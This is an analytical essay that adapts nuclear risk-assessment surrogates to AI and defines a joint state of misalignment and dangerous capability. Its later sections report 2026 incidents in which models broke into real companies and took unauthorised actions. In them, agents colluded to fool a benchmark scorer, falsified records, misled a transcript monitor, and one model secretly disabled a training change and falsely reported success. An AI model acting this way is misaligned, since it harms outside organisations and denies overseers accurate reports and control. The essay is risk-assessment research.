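# Defining a catastrophe-relevant AI state as misalignment combined with dangerous capability

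## Why risk analysts estimate an intermediate state

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) follows chains of events from a first failure to harm and estimates how likely each chain is. It suits machines whose worst accidents are too rare for past cases to show how often they happen. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) traces PRA's rise to the Apollo space programme and lists nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and waste management among the industries that use it.

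Some researchers would like comparable estimates for advanced AI. They fear a catastrophe caused by a model that acts against the people who built it or use it. No such catastrophe has happened, so analysts cannot calculate a rate from past cases. They can instead estimate how often an earlier condition occurs that could lead to catastrophe. The deployment of a misaligned model, meaning one disposed to act against what its developers or users intend, is an obvious candidate, but counting such deployments would reveal little about the risk of catastrophe because the count would include models too weak to do much damage. Nuclear regulators have used an intermediate condition since the 1980s, and their experience suggests what makes one useful.

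### How a reactor risk assessment works

A reactor PRA begins with an initiating event, a plant upset that requires the reactor to shut down. One example is the loss of electricity from the outside grid. The fuel stays hot after shutdown and needs cooling, and the cooling pumps need power, so the emergency diesel generators have to start. If all the generators fail, the electric pumps stop even if nothing is wrong with the pumps themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this case in its glossary of risk terms to illustrate a minimal cutset, the smallest combination of failures that leads to core damage.

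The analyst estimates the chain's frequency by multiplying how often the grid connection fails by the probability that all the generators then fail too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once in twenty years and that all its generators fail in one of every thousand such losses. The chain then occurs once in 20,000 years on average. One batch of bad fuel oil can disable every generator at once, so an analyst who treated generator failures as independent could get an answer far too low. Adding up the frequencies of all the chains gives a total, which nuclear engineers express per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year.

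The end state is the condition at which a risk model stops following a chain of events and counts it. A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage. A Level 2 PRA continues through fuel melting and the response of the containment, the steel or concrete structure around the reactor, and stops at a release of radioactive material. A Level 3 PRA follows that release into the surrounding population and estimates its health effects.

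### Why the regulator counts damaged cores instead of deaths

The NRC is ultimately concerned with deaths. Its 1986 policy statement set two quantitative health objectives. The first is that an average person within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The second sets the same limit on the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles, relative to their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes the origins of both objectives.

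The Electric Power Research Institute's *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) gives numerical ceilings for the risks of prompt death and cancer. Americans die in accidents at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per year, so the ceiling for prompt death is a thousandth of that, or 5 in 10 million. The background rate for cancer is about 2 in 1,000, so its ceiling is 2 in a million.

Checking a plant against these ceilings directly requires a full Level 3 PRA, which is expensive and adds uncertainty at every stage. Besides the failure rates of pumps and generators, the analyst must estimate how melting fuel behaves, how strong the containment is under conditions it has rarely or never faced, and how quickly people would evacuate. The commissioners acknowledged in 1986 that much of this uncertainty came from a lack of experience with severe accidents.

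The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses surrogates in its daily work. These are intermediate end states that analysts estimate in place of the final harm because they are easier to estimate and closely tied to that harm. Core damage frequency stands in for cancer deaths, and large early release frequency stands in for prompt deaths. NRC staff defined a large early release as a significant, unmitigated release from containment that occurs before people nearby have effectively evacuated, so that prompt health effects are possible.

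| Harm | Health objective (per person per year) | Surrogate | Subsidiary objective (per reactor-year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal cancer, within 10 miles | 2 in 1,000,000 | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 |
| Prompt death, within 1 mile | 5 in 10,000,000 | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 |

The provisional goals of 1983 included the figure of 1 in 10,000 as a limit on large-scale core melt. The final statement three years later omitted it, but in 1990 the commissioners restored it as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", and it has remained subsidiary since. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, writing as the NRC's executive director for operations, advised against making the number a fundamental goal, partly because it could be stricter than the health objectives for most plants and so in effect become a new safety standard.

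The regulator found it harder to define a large release. The 1986 statement proposed a ceiling of one in a million per reactor-year for a "large release" but didn't say what counted as large. Staff worked on a definition until 1993, then gave up because they had found that any definition, combined with that ceiling, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. EPRI introduced the narrower idea of a large early release in 1995, and NRC staff proposed their own version two years later.

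A surrogate is linked to the final harm by its conversion factor, which is the probability of catastrophe given that the surrogate state has occurred. For the reactor objectives, the harm is the death of one resident. In an NRC demonstration described by EPRI, the average risk of prompt death was about 0.03, given one of the more severe releases at the Surry plant in Virginia. Multiplying that by the permitted release frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year gives 3 in 10 million per year, which is within the health objective of 5 in 10 million.

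A newer NRC study estimated the conditional risk of prompt death at 1.5 in a million for the most serious releases at one plant, about 20,000 times lower than the earlier figure. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different studies. The estimate fell because the newer analyses found that a release both large enough to kill quickly and fast enough to reach people before they evacuate is extremely unlikely. EPRI concluded that large early release frequency "may not be a very meaningful risk metric" for decisions. The cancer surrogate has held up better. Even if every damaged core led to a release like the worse of the accidents studied at one plant, a reactor exactly at the core damage limit would pose a cancer risk about 70 times lower than the objective allows.

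### What counts as core damage

An old NRC web page, *Core Damage Frequency*, explains the term as the likelihood of an accident that could damage the fuel in the reactor. Read literally, that would include quite minor damage, and the frequency of minor damage would be a poor guide to deaths outside the plant site.

The technical definition is narrower. It comes from the PRA standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, which the NRC glossary quotes. The core must have lost its covering of water and heated up to the point where engineers expect prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage. The damage must also involve "enough of the core, if released, to result in offsite public health effects".

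Because the definition includes the words "if released", an accident counts as core damage even if the containment holds and nobody outside receives a dose. It counts because the damaged fuel could have hurt the public had it escaped. Core damage also comes before core melt, although people sometimes use the terms as synonyms. Level 1 analysts count the onset of damage, when operators may still be able to stop the accident. The end state therefore covers accidents with the potential for serious harm above a minimum size.

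### Three tests of a good surrogate

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, drew up its own criteria for subsidiary objectives. Among other things, an objective should be consistent with the goal above it, simpler than that goal, and broadly applicable, and it should not be so conservative that it creates a new policy. These criteria are for regulators setting limits, but the nuclear experience suggests three tests for an analyst choosing an end state.

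The first is coverage, meaning that nearly every route to catastrophe should pass through the surrogate state. Core damage does well on this because most of the dangerous material in a reactor is in its fuel, but its coverage is incomplete. The 1983 goals left out sabotage and the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle. Core damage also fits some newer reactor designs so poorly that, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains, applicants propose their own risk metrics under the NRC's latest licensing rule.

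A surrogate must also be easier to estimate than the catastrophe. Core damage is clearly easier, because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to leave records, and a Level 1 analysis can stop without modeling how fuel melts. Even so, when the advisory committee proposed its first trial goals in 1980, it doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that large-scale fuel melt was much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, given earthquakes, sabotage and other causes of multiple failure.

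The conversion factor should also be reasonably stable, over time and across the cases grouped together. Otherwise the analyst cannot convert a count of surrogate events into a risk. The prompt-death figures above show how far a factor can move as knowledge improves, though there it moved in the safe direction and left the old limit stricter than necessary. Regulators can also keep a factor low by setting design targets. The advisory committee recommended that a core melt should have less than one chance in ten of leading to a large release, and the NRC accepted a similar target for the containments of one generation of new reactors.

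### The counterpart for AI

Existing frameworks for applying PRA to AI use harm as the end state rather than stopping at an intermediate one. Wisakanto and colleagues note that nuclear assessments quantify the sequences leading to core damage, but their own method runs from "aspects" of an AI system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, to impacts on society. Assessors place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, often an order of magnitude wide, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues extend the method to societal impacts because they want to cover indirect effects that spread through society, and because they doubt that anyone can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power grid.

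In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper led by the organisation SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also model risk from hazard to harm. They criticise most public attempts to estimate AI risk for measuring only what AI models can do. A capability score, they write, is an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. Their criticism also applies to an intermediate end state, because a count of dangerous deployments is not in units of harm. Neither is core damage frequency, but regulators can use it because they have some understanding of what follows core damage.

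The case for stopping earlier is that people know least about the last part of the chain. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer makes this point in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models of their plants, while AI companies have benchmarks. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

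The deployment of a misaligned model is a good surrogate for catastrophes in which a model itself works against people's intentions. It does not cover others, such as those caused by misuse. A terrorist could get help from an obedient model, so misuse requires a separate analysis.

This state meets the ease-of-estimation criterion, though less clearly than core damage does. Developers can test many models for signs of misalignment, whereas there are no AI catastrophes to study. But misalignment can be what reliability engineers call a hidden failure, one that does not show in normal operation, like a flat spare tyre. A MIRI essay raises the concern that training a model to pass tests for deception may also train it to deceive better, which would turn visible failures into hidden ones. A misaligned model can also resemble a saboteur more than a worn-out pump, and the NRC left sabotage out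 of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk.

Where the candidate fails is stability, because it counts weak and strong models alike. Write M for misalignment and C for dangerous capability. The conversion factor for misaligned deployments is then a weighted average:

P(catastrophe | M) = P(catastrophe | M and C) × P(C | M) + P(catastrophe | M and not C) × P(not C | M)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe if it has dangerous capability and almost none if it is weak. If 1 in 100 misaligned deployments involves a dangerously capable model, the average chance that a misaligned deployment causes a catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000. If half of them do, the chance is about 1 in 20, which is fifty times higher even though no model has become more dangerous. An analyst who kept using the figure from a period of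 weak models would underestimate the risk fiftyfold, and one who compared two companies by their number of misaligned deployments could easily rank their risk in the wrong order.

The proposed repair is to count a deployment only if the model is both misaligned and capable above a threshold. In full, the terms are these:

- Misalignment (M) is a model's disposition to act against what its developers or users intend, as distinct from honest error. Published definitions differ on the details, and the choice among them affects the count.
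- Dangerous capability (C) is an ability, or set of abilities, sufficient to carry out a specified route to catastrophe if the model tried. The capability threshold is the level at which the analyst starts to count a capability as dangerous.
- The joint state (M and C) is a deployed model that is both misaligned and above the capability threshold.

No published risk assessment appears to have formally adopted the joint state as its end state, but the technical definition of core damage is similar. Core damage depends on whether the damaged fuel would harm the public if it were released, much as C depends on whether the model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. Both definitions exclude harmless cases by setting a minimum size for the potential harm.

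The analogy to reactor core damage is imperfect because misalignment and capability are separate properties of an AI model, and each needs its own evidence. For a reactor, engineers can use the same physical models of the fuel to judge both whether the core is severely damaged and whether the damage is extensive enough to threaten the public. AI models above the capability threshold will also differ in how capable they are, so adding the threshold narrows the spread of conversion factors without eliminating it. The threshold may also be hard to set. NRC staff spent years trying to define how large a "large release" should be.

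## Why a misaligned but weak model is thought to pose little catastrophic risk

Counting only models that are both misaligned and dangerously capable works as a measure of risk if the excluded models add little to the total. In the formula above, P(catastrophe | M and not C) has to be close to zero, and the invented example took that for granted. The reasoning behind the assumption goes roughly like this:

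1. A model can cause a catastrophe by its own actions only by completing some demanding route, such as shutting down a country's power supply and keeping it down.
2. A weak model cannot complete any such route.
3. When a weak model misbehaves, people notice and correct it before the harm grows.
4. Its misalignment therefore adds little catastrophic risk.

The more weak models outnumber dangerously capable ones, the smaller the risk from each weak model must be for their combined risk to be negligible. In the earlier example, a dangerously capable misaligned model had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1 in 100 misaligned deployments involved such a model. If each misaligned but weak model had a 1 in 1,000 chance, weak models would account for about half of the total risk, and a count of models that are both misaligned and dangerously capable would miss it. To keep the missing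 share under a tenth, the chance for each weak model would have to be below about 1 in 9,000. If half of all misaligned deployments were dangerously capable, a chance below about 1 in 90 would be enough.

The claim that a weak model cannot complete any route to catastrophe is partly true by definition, because dangerous capability means being able to carry out a specified route. The definition doesn't settle whether the analyst has listed all the routes, or whether "the model" means a single copy with no tools or thousands of copies with passwords.

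### Incidents from 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which models acted against real organisations, all during testing or automated evaluation. These incidents provide a rough check of the argument.

In the mildest case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip on July 18 about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

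It is debatable whether Claude's false homicide tip to Philadelphia police was misalignment. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, buying things, giving out personal details or sending anything destructive, but the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Nobody at Anthropic wanted a fabricated witness statement, but the model had been told to make up tasks and may simply have made one up badly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, and describes the real-world impact of all such cases found so far as minimal. Capability is easier to judge, since almost any current model can fill in a web form.

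Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four other incidents that were more serious. In each, Anthropic gave a model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar after failing to abort its task.

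In July, when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic thought that the first three cases were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, a habit of reading evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and it mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

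These models could break into companies without help, so they are not weak in any ordinary sense. But in each run a single copy was trying to finish its exercise, and Anthropic found no other goals, no coordination and no attempts to hide evidence.

The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. Many had received tasks that a flaw in the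 benchmark made impossible.

The agents in this case were clearly misaligned, because they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks. It is less clear how much harm they did. Hundreds of them obtained data and tried to gain deeper access, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the investigation did not cover the extent of the security compromise.

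Neither company scored its incidents on misalignment and dangerous capability. The table applies those definitions to the published accounts.

| Incident | Misaligned? | Above the capability threshold? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, false police tip | Debatable | No | The tip went to spam |
| Mythos 5, malicious package | Yes | Depends on the route chosen | PyPI's automatic removal of the package; a narrow aim |
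| Opus 4.7, attack on a company | Yes, through recklessness | Depends on the route chosen | A narrow aim |
| Internal research model, break-ins | Yes, but less severe | Depends on the route chosen | The model stopped when it realised the systems were real |
| Early Opus 4.6, break-ins | Not yet studied in depth | Depends on the route chosen | Not reported |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Yes | Unknown for the group as a whole | A narrow aim; many runs ended on July 12 |

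A catastrophe does not appear to have been within reach in any of them. METR's wider collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, supports a similar judgment about AI agents more generally. Some of its incidents approached the severity needed to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run outside their developer's control. But the agents appeared to be far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

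The incidents also show that the definition of the joint state, which covers deployed models, must count internal use and testing with real access as deployment. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. An analyst who took "deployed" to mean "released to customers" would exclude that model, however capable it was.

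### Access, numbers and short plans

A weak model can do great damage if someone gives it control of something important. Suppose an operator lets a model of modest ability run the valves at a chemical plant, where one wrong command could release a toxic cloud. The model could cause the release without a long plan or unusual skill. In the real cases, too, the harmful step was sometimes simple. Haiku 4.5 only had to submit a form, and deleting a company's records is easy for anyone already inside its systems.

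The usual reply is to judge the whole system, meaning the model together with its affordances. A modest model that controls dangerous valves can then count as dangerously capable, even if the same model in a chat window would not. This seems right, but it makes capability depend partly on what customers connect the model to, and a developer testing it before release cannot know all of that.

Misalignment also matters less in such a case. If one bad command at a plant could poison a town, a perfectly aligned model could also give that command by mistake. The plant needs an interlock, and ordinary accident analysis should cover most of the risk.

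Large numbers of copies are a harder problem for the argument because they can change what the model is able to do. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Testing a single copy would have missed the abilities that came from this division of labour.

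Thousands of copies of one model can also fail together because they can share the same flaw. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Even if the copies don't cooperate, running a model many times raises the chance that something goes wrong. If each run independently had a one in a million chance of causing some serious harm, 10,000 runs would have about a 1 in 100 chance of causing it at least once.

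The systems reply also works here, as long as evaluators test groups of agents at roughly the scale companies use. But adding copies does not supply every missing ability. If a route to catastrophe requires a scientific insight that no copy can produce, even a thousand copies may get stuck at that step.

Whether a model is "weak" also has to be judged separately for each route to catastrophe, since models are much better at some things than others. A model could be mediocre on most tests and still cross the threshold for one route. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they underplayed this unevenness and so underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. Their admission carries some weight because they are among the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe.

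### Whether people notice and correct the failures

The incidents give little support to the claim that people will notice. Philadelphia police learned about the false tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. According to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the three companies that Claude models broke into in the first set of cases did not notice. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts and found it in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

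In a test, the monitor Anthropic uses to review completed transcripts flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. The company's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

The harm nevertheless stayed fairly small, partly because of ordinary defences. The Philadelphia tip went to spam without anyone knowing that an AI had written it, and PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, according to Virtualization Review (2026). But the harm was small mainly because the models were only trying to get a passing score or a flag, the piece of secret data that proves a hacking exercise complete. The argument for ignoring weak models relies on human correction to limit harm, but in these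 cases the limit came largely from the models' narrow goals, and a misaligned model with broader goals might not stop at so little.

People did make corrections once they knew. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes new safeguards, including monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. In October, the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

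Kapoor and Narayanan are more reassured by the year's events. They see the incidents mainly as a security problem and think known methods for controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify specific dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, and build defences against each. They also think the events support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the bad behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which gave society time to react.

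Much of the evidence is consistent with the view that weak misaligned models pose little catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had falsified the record of their own commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, but the falsifications were all small, and Greenblatt describes them as easy to notice. However, researchers can study only the incidents that somebody found, so the sample is biased towards clumsy agents. Warnings also help only if companies act on them, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

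Late discovery matters more when the harm grows in the meantime. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), also from Apollo Research, sorts events by severity and by persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. The false tip got no worse during the eleven weeks it sat in a spam folder, but a flaw in the training of the next model could get much worse in that time.

### The misalignment cycle

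Pistillo and colleagues describe this danger as a "misalignment cycle". AI companies are handing more and more of their research to AI agents, and they cannot reliably tell whether those agents are misaligned. A misaligned agent could corrupt the data or reward signals used to train its successor, or slow down research on making that successor safe. It could also sabotage the successor's evaluations, so that the company deploys it without knowing what is wrong with it. The successor would then be misaligned and more capable, and could do the same to the next model.

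By the time anyone noticed a mistake made early in this process, the company might have retired the model that made it and be relying on that model's descendants to investigate. People already read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

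The cycle remains hypothetical. The real incidents that Pistillo and colleagues cite as precedents are attempts to hack outside organisations and government websites, not to tamper with a successor. The closest evidence comes from a simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which placed models in a fictional research project at an AI company. The project was about to train away some of a model's ability to report on itself, and the agent running the experiments had already objected. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the intervention, reported that the training had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

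Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. The other eleven models hid an intervention only once in 220 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly. These results show that at least one model would covertly alter another model's training under some conditions. They don't measure how often this would happen in a real laboratory, because Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures and, in 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output included a suspicion that it was in a test.

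One reply to the objection that a weak misaligned model could corrupt its successor is that any model able to do so undetected is not weak. It has an ability that leads to catastrophe by a longer route, so the analyst should add that route to the list of dangers to assess. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report was broad enough to include such routes, since it covered autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes".

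That reply is more convincing for deliberate sabotage than for bad habits. Companies already use agents to filter training data and supply reward signals. A mediocre model that tends to excuse rule-breaking could pass that tendency on by rewarding it, with no plan and very little skill. Calling this dangerous capability would stretch the term to cover almost any model used in the training process.

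If a misaligned but weak model spoils the training of a strong one, the strong model causes the catastrophe. It is counted as a joint state of misalignment and dangerous capability when the company deploys it. The weak model is more like an initiating event, such as the loss of outside power to a nuclear reactor. Counting both models as end states would count one chain of events twice. But leaving weak models out of the chain altogether would lead an analyst to underestimate how often joint states will occur, just as a reactor analyst could not estimate core damage while ignoring power cuts.

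### What survives of the argument

The claim is defensible in a narrower form. A misaligned model adds little direct risk if all its copies together, with the access they actually have, fall short of every known route to catastrophe. The model may also add risk indirectly through the models it helps to train, and the analyst must trace that risk as part of the chain leading to later states that combine misalignment with dangerous capability. This version of the claim does not depend on people noticing failures in time, which matters because some of the 2026 incidents went undetected for long periods. It still depends on the list of known routes being reasonably complete.

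Even if misaligned but weak models pose little catastrophic risk, an analyst who discards their records can lose a great deal of information. Reactor engineers know how often generators fail because they keep records of failures that didn't damage the core. The 2026 incidents are the closest AI has to such records, but a count of states that combine misalignment with dangerous capability would include none of them if the capability threshold were high.

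Anthropic's four cases hold lessons for stronger models. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely. It later built a 12-scenario test that scores models from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. One likely contributor to the misalignment was Anthropic's decision, which it now considers a mistake, to drop some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It dropped them partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and because employees found the version without them more usable.

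Such evidence may not fully apply to future models, which could be better at recognising tests and hiding what they do. In a simulated hacking exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the two newer models about 30 per cent. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident itself, the newer models did harmful things only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the result does not show how they would treat a real target.

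## Published definitions that require both misalignment and capability

Researchers were pairing misalignment with capability years before the incidents of 2026, either to test an argument or to plan evaluations. Lawmakers later did the same to decide what companies must report. Nobody appears to have paired the two in order to count cases, and as of early December 2026, no published risk assessment seems to use the combination as its end state.

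Two hazard analyses of loss of control draw on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety-engineering method that looks for ways that whoever controls a process could issue the wrong command, or issue the right one without effect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) starts from six kinds of loss to an organisation, including lost revenue and the loss of human control over its own infrastructure or code. These losses are harms, which come later in the causal chain than the joint state of misalignment and dangerous capability.

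*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) comes closer because it lists hidden misalignment and underestimated capability as separate causes. A developer may think testing has confirmed a model's alignment when the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Or the developer may build safeguards for a weaker model than the one it has. Both causes involve a developer's mistaken belief, so neither would cover a company that knowingly deployed a dangerous model.

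### Systems that plan for power

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains the most careful of the early definitions. Carlsmith had to define which systems to worry about in order to assign a probability to each step of a six-step argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

Carlsmith calls those systems APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model includes the effects of gaining power, so they can predict about as well as a human what would happen if they got more computing power or stopped people from switching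 them off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, doesn't qualify because it plans ahead but models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it produces the plan to advance some objective.

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend and that comes from a problem with its objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

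Carlsmith's argument concerns misaligned systems that try to gain or keep power in ways their designers didn't intend. Much misaligned behaviour falls outside it. For example, a program that runs an electricity grid might cut off one town during certain storms because its objectives are faulty. The harm could be serious, but the program isn't trying to acquire more computers or stop engineers from replacing it.

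A system is fully aligned with respect to power-seeking if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in an unintended way. It is practically aligned if no input it will actually receive would do so. Carlsmith thinks full alignment would be far safer, but that practical alignment is what ultimately matters. The choice between these definitions would greatly affect a count of misaligned deployments, because two companies could run identical copies of a model and only one might ever give it an input that leads it to seek power.

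Here, M is a disposition to seek power in unintended ways on the inputs the system will receive in deployment, and C is having all three APS properties. A deployed system that met both conditions would be in the joint state. No step in Carlsmith's argument corresponds exactly to that state. The nearest step already describes a catastrophe, in which deployed APS systems seek power with high impact, which Carlsmith illustrates as collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage.

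The two conditions also overlap. Planning and strategic awareness are part of the capability condition (C), but they are also why Carlsmith expects a misaligned system to seek power. A system has to understand its situation and plan ahead to work out that power would help with almost any objective.

Carlsmith had not heard of a capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists. The APS definition leans towards "necessary", so it includes some weaker systems that might not pose much of a threat, even in large numbers. For an analyst who wants a surrogate, this low bar gives good coverage but leaves a wide spread of conversion factors, the problem that the capability condition was meant to fix. Among stricter thresholds, Carlsmith prefers the level of automation at which machines can do roughly any job better and more cheaply than people. That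 threshold would narrow the spread, but Carlsmith thinks the danger could arrive before it is reached.

### When capability alone decides

Two years later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing models for a similar pair of properties. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dangerous capability evaluations would test how far a model is able to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations would test how far it has the propensity to do so. Extreme harm here means something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable political upheaval.

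Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities. Some are useful for attack, such as hacking, persuasion and acquiring weapons. Others would help a model escape oversight, such as knowing whether it is being tested, or breaking out of its local environment and paying for its own computing. They expected the worst scenarios to involve several of these capabilities at once, and noted that a model can make up for a missing one by getting help from users, hired workers or other AI systems.

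The alignment evaluations would test whether a model pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown, or colludes with other AI systems against human interests. They would also test whether it resists malicious users who want to use its dangerous abilities. This last test goes beyond M as defined above, because a model that helps a terrorist on request is obeying its user, even though it is not behaving as its developer intended.

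The paper applies the joint condition most directly to training. It says developers should avoid training models that are capable and misaligned enough to pose an extreme risk, and should delay or pause a training run if test results are worrying enough. For deployment, Shevlane and colleagues offer a simpler rule, which treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. The developer then has to supply very strong evidence of good behaviour before release, so the rule in effect presumes misalignment until someone shows otherwise.

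That rule is sensible for a gate, since wrongly releasing a dangerous model does much more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one, but it would be a poor way to count. An analyst who used it to record every highly dangerous model would be counting C alone, and the conversion factor would then depend on how many capable models were misaligned. The invented figure from earlier was a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from each model that is both misaligned and dangerously capable. At that rate, leaving aside misuse and accidents, the average capable model would carry a 1 in 20 risk if half of all capable models were misaligned. If better alignment reduced that share to 1 in 100, the average risk would fall to 1 in 1,000, but the count of capable models would not reflect the improvement. Counting misaligned models alone has a similar problem, because it misses changes in risk when capabilities rise.

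### The environment as a third condition

More recent definitions usually add a condition about where the model is running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research for policymakers with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as lead author, names three factors that would allow a severe loss of control, where recovery would be extremely costly or impossible. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them harmfully. They would also have to be deployed where they have, or can get, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

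The capabilities include planning and acting autonomously, deceiving people, evading monitors and self-copying. Experts do not agree on what combination or level would be enough. According to the report, it is also hard to say when a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that governments should require safeguards, partly because capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands. The report defines the capabilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assumptions about its inner states.

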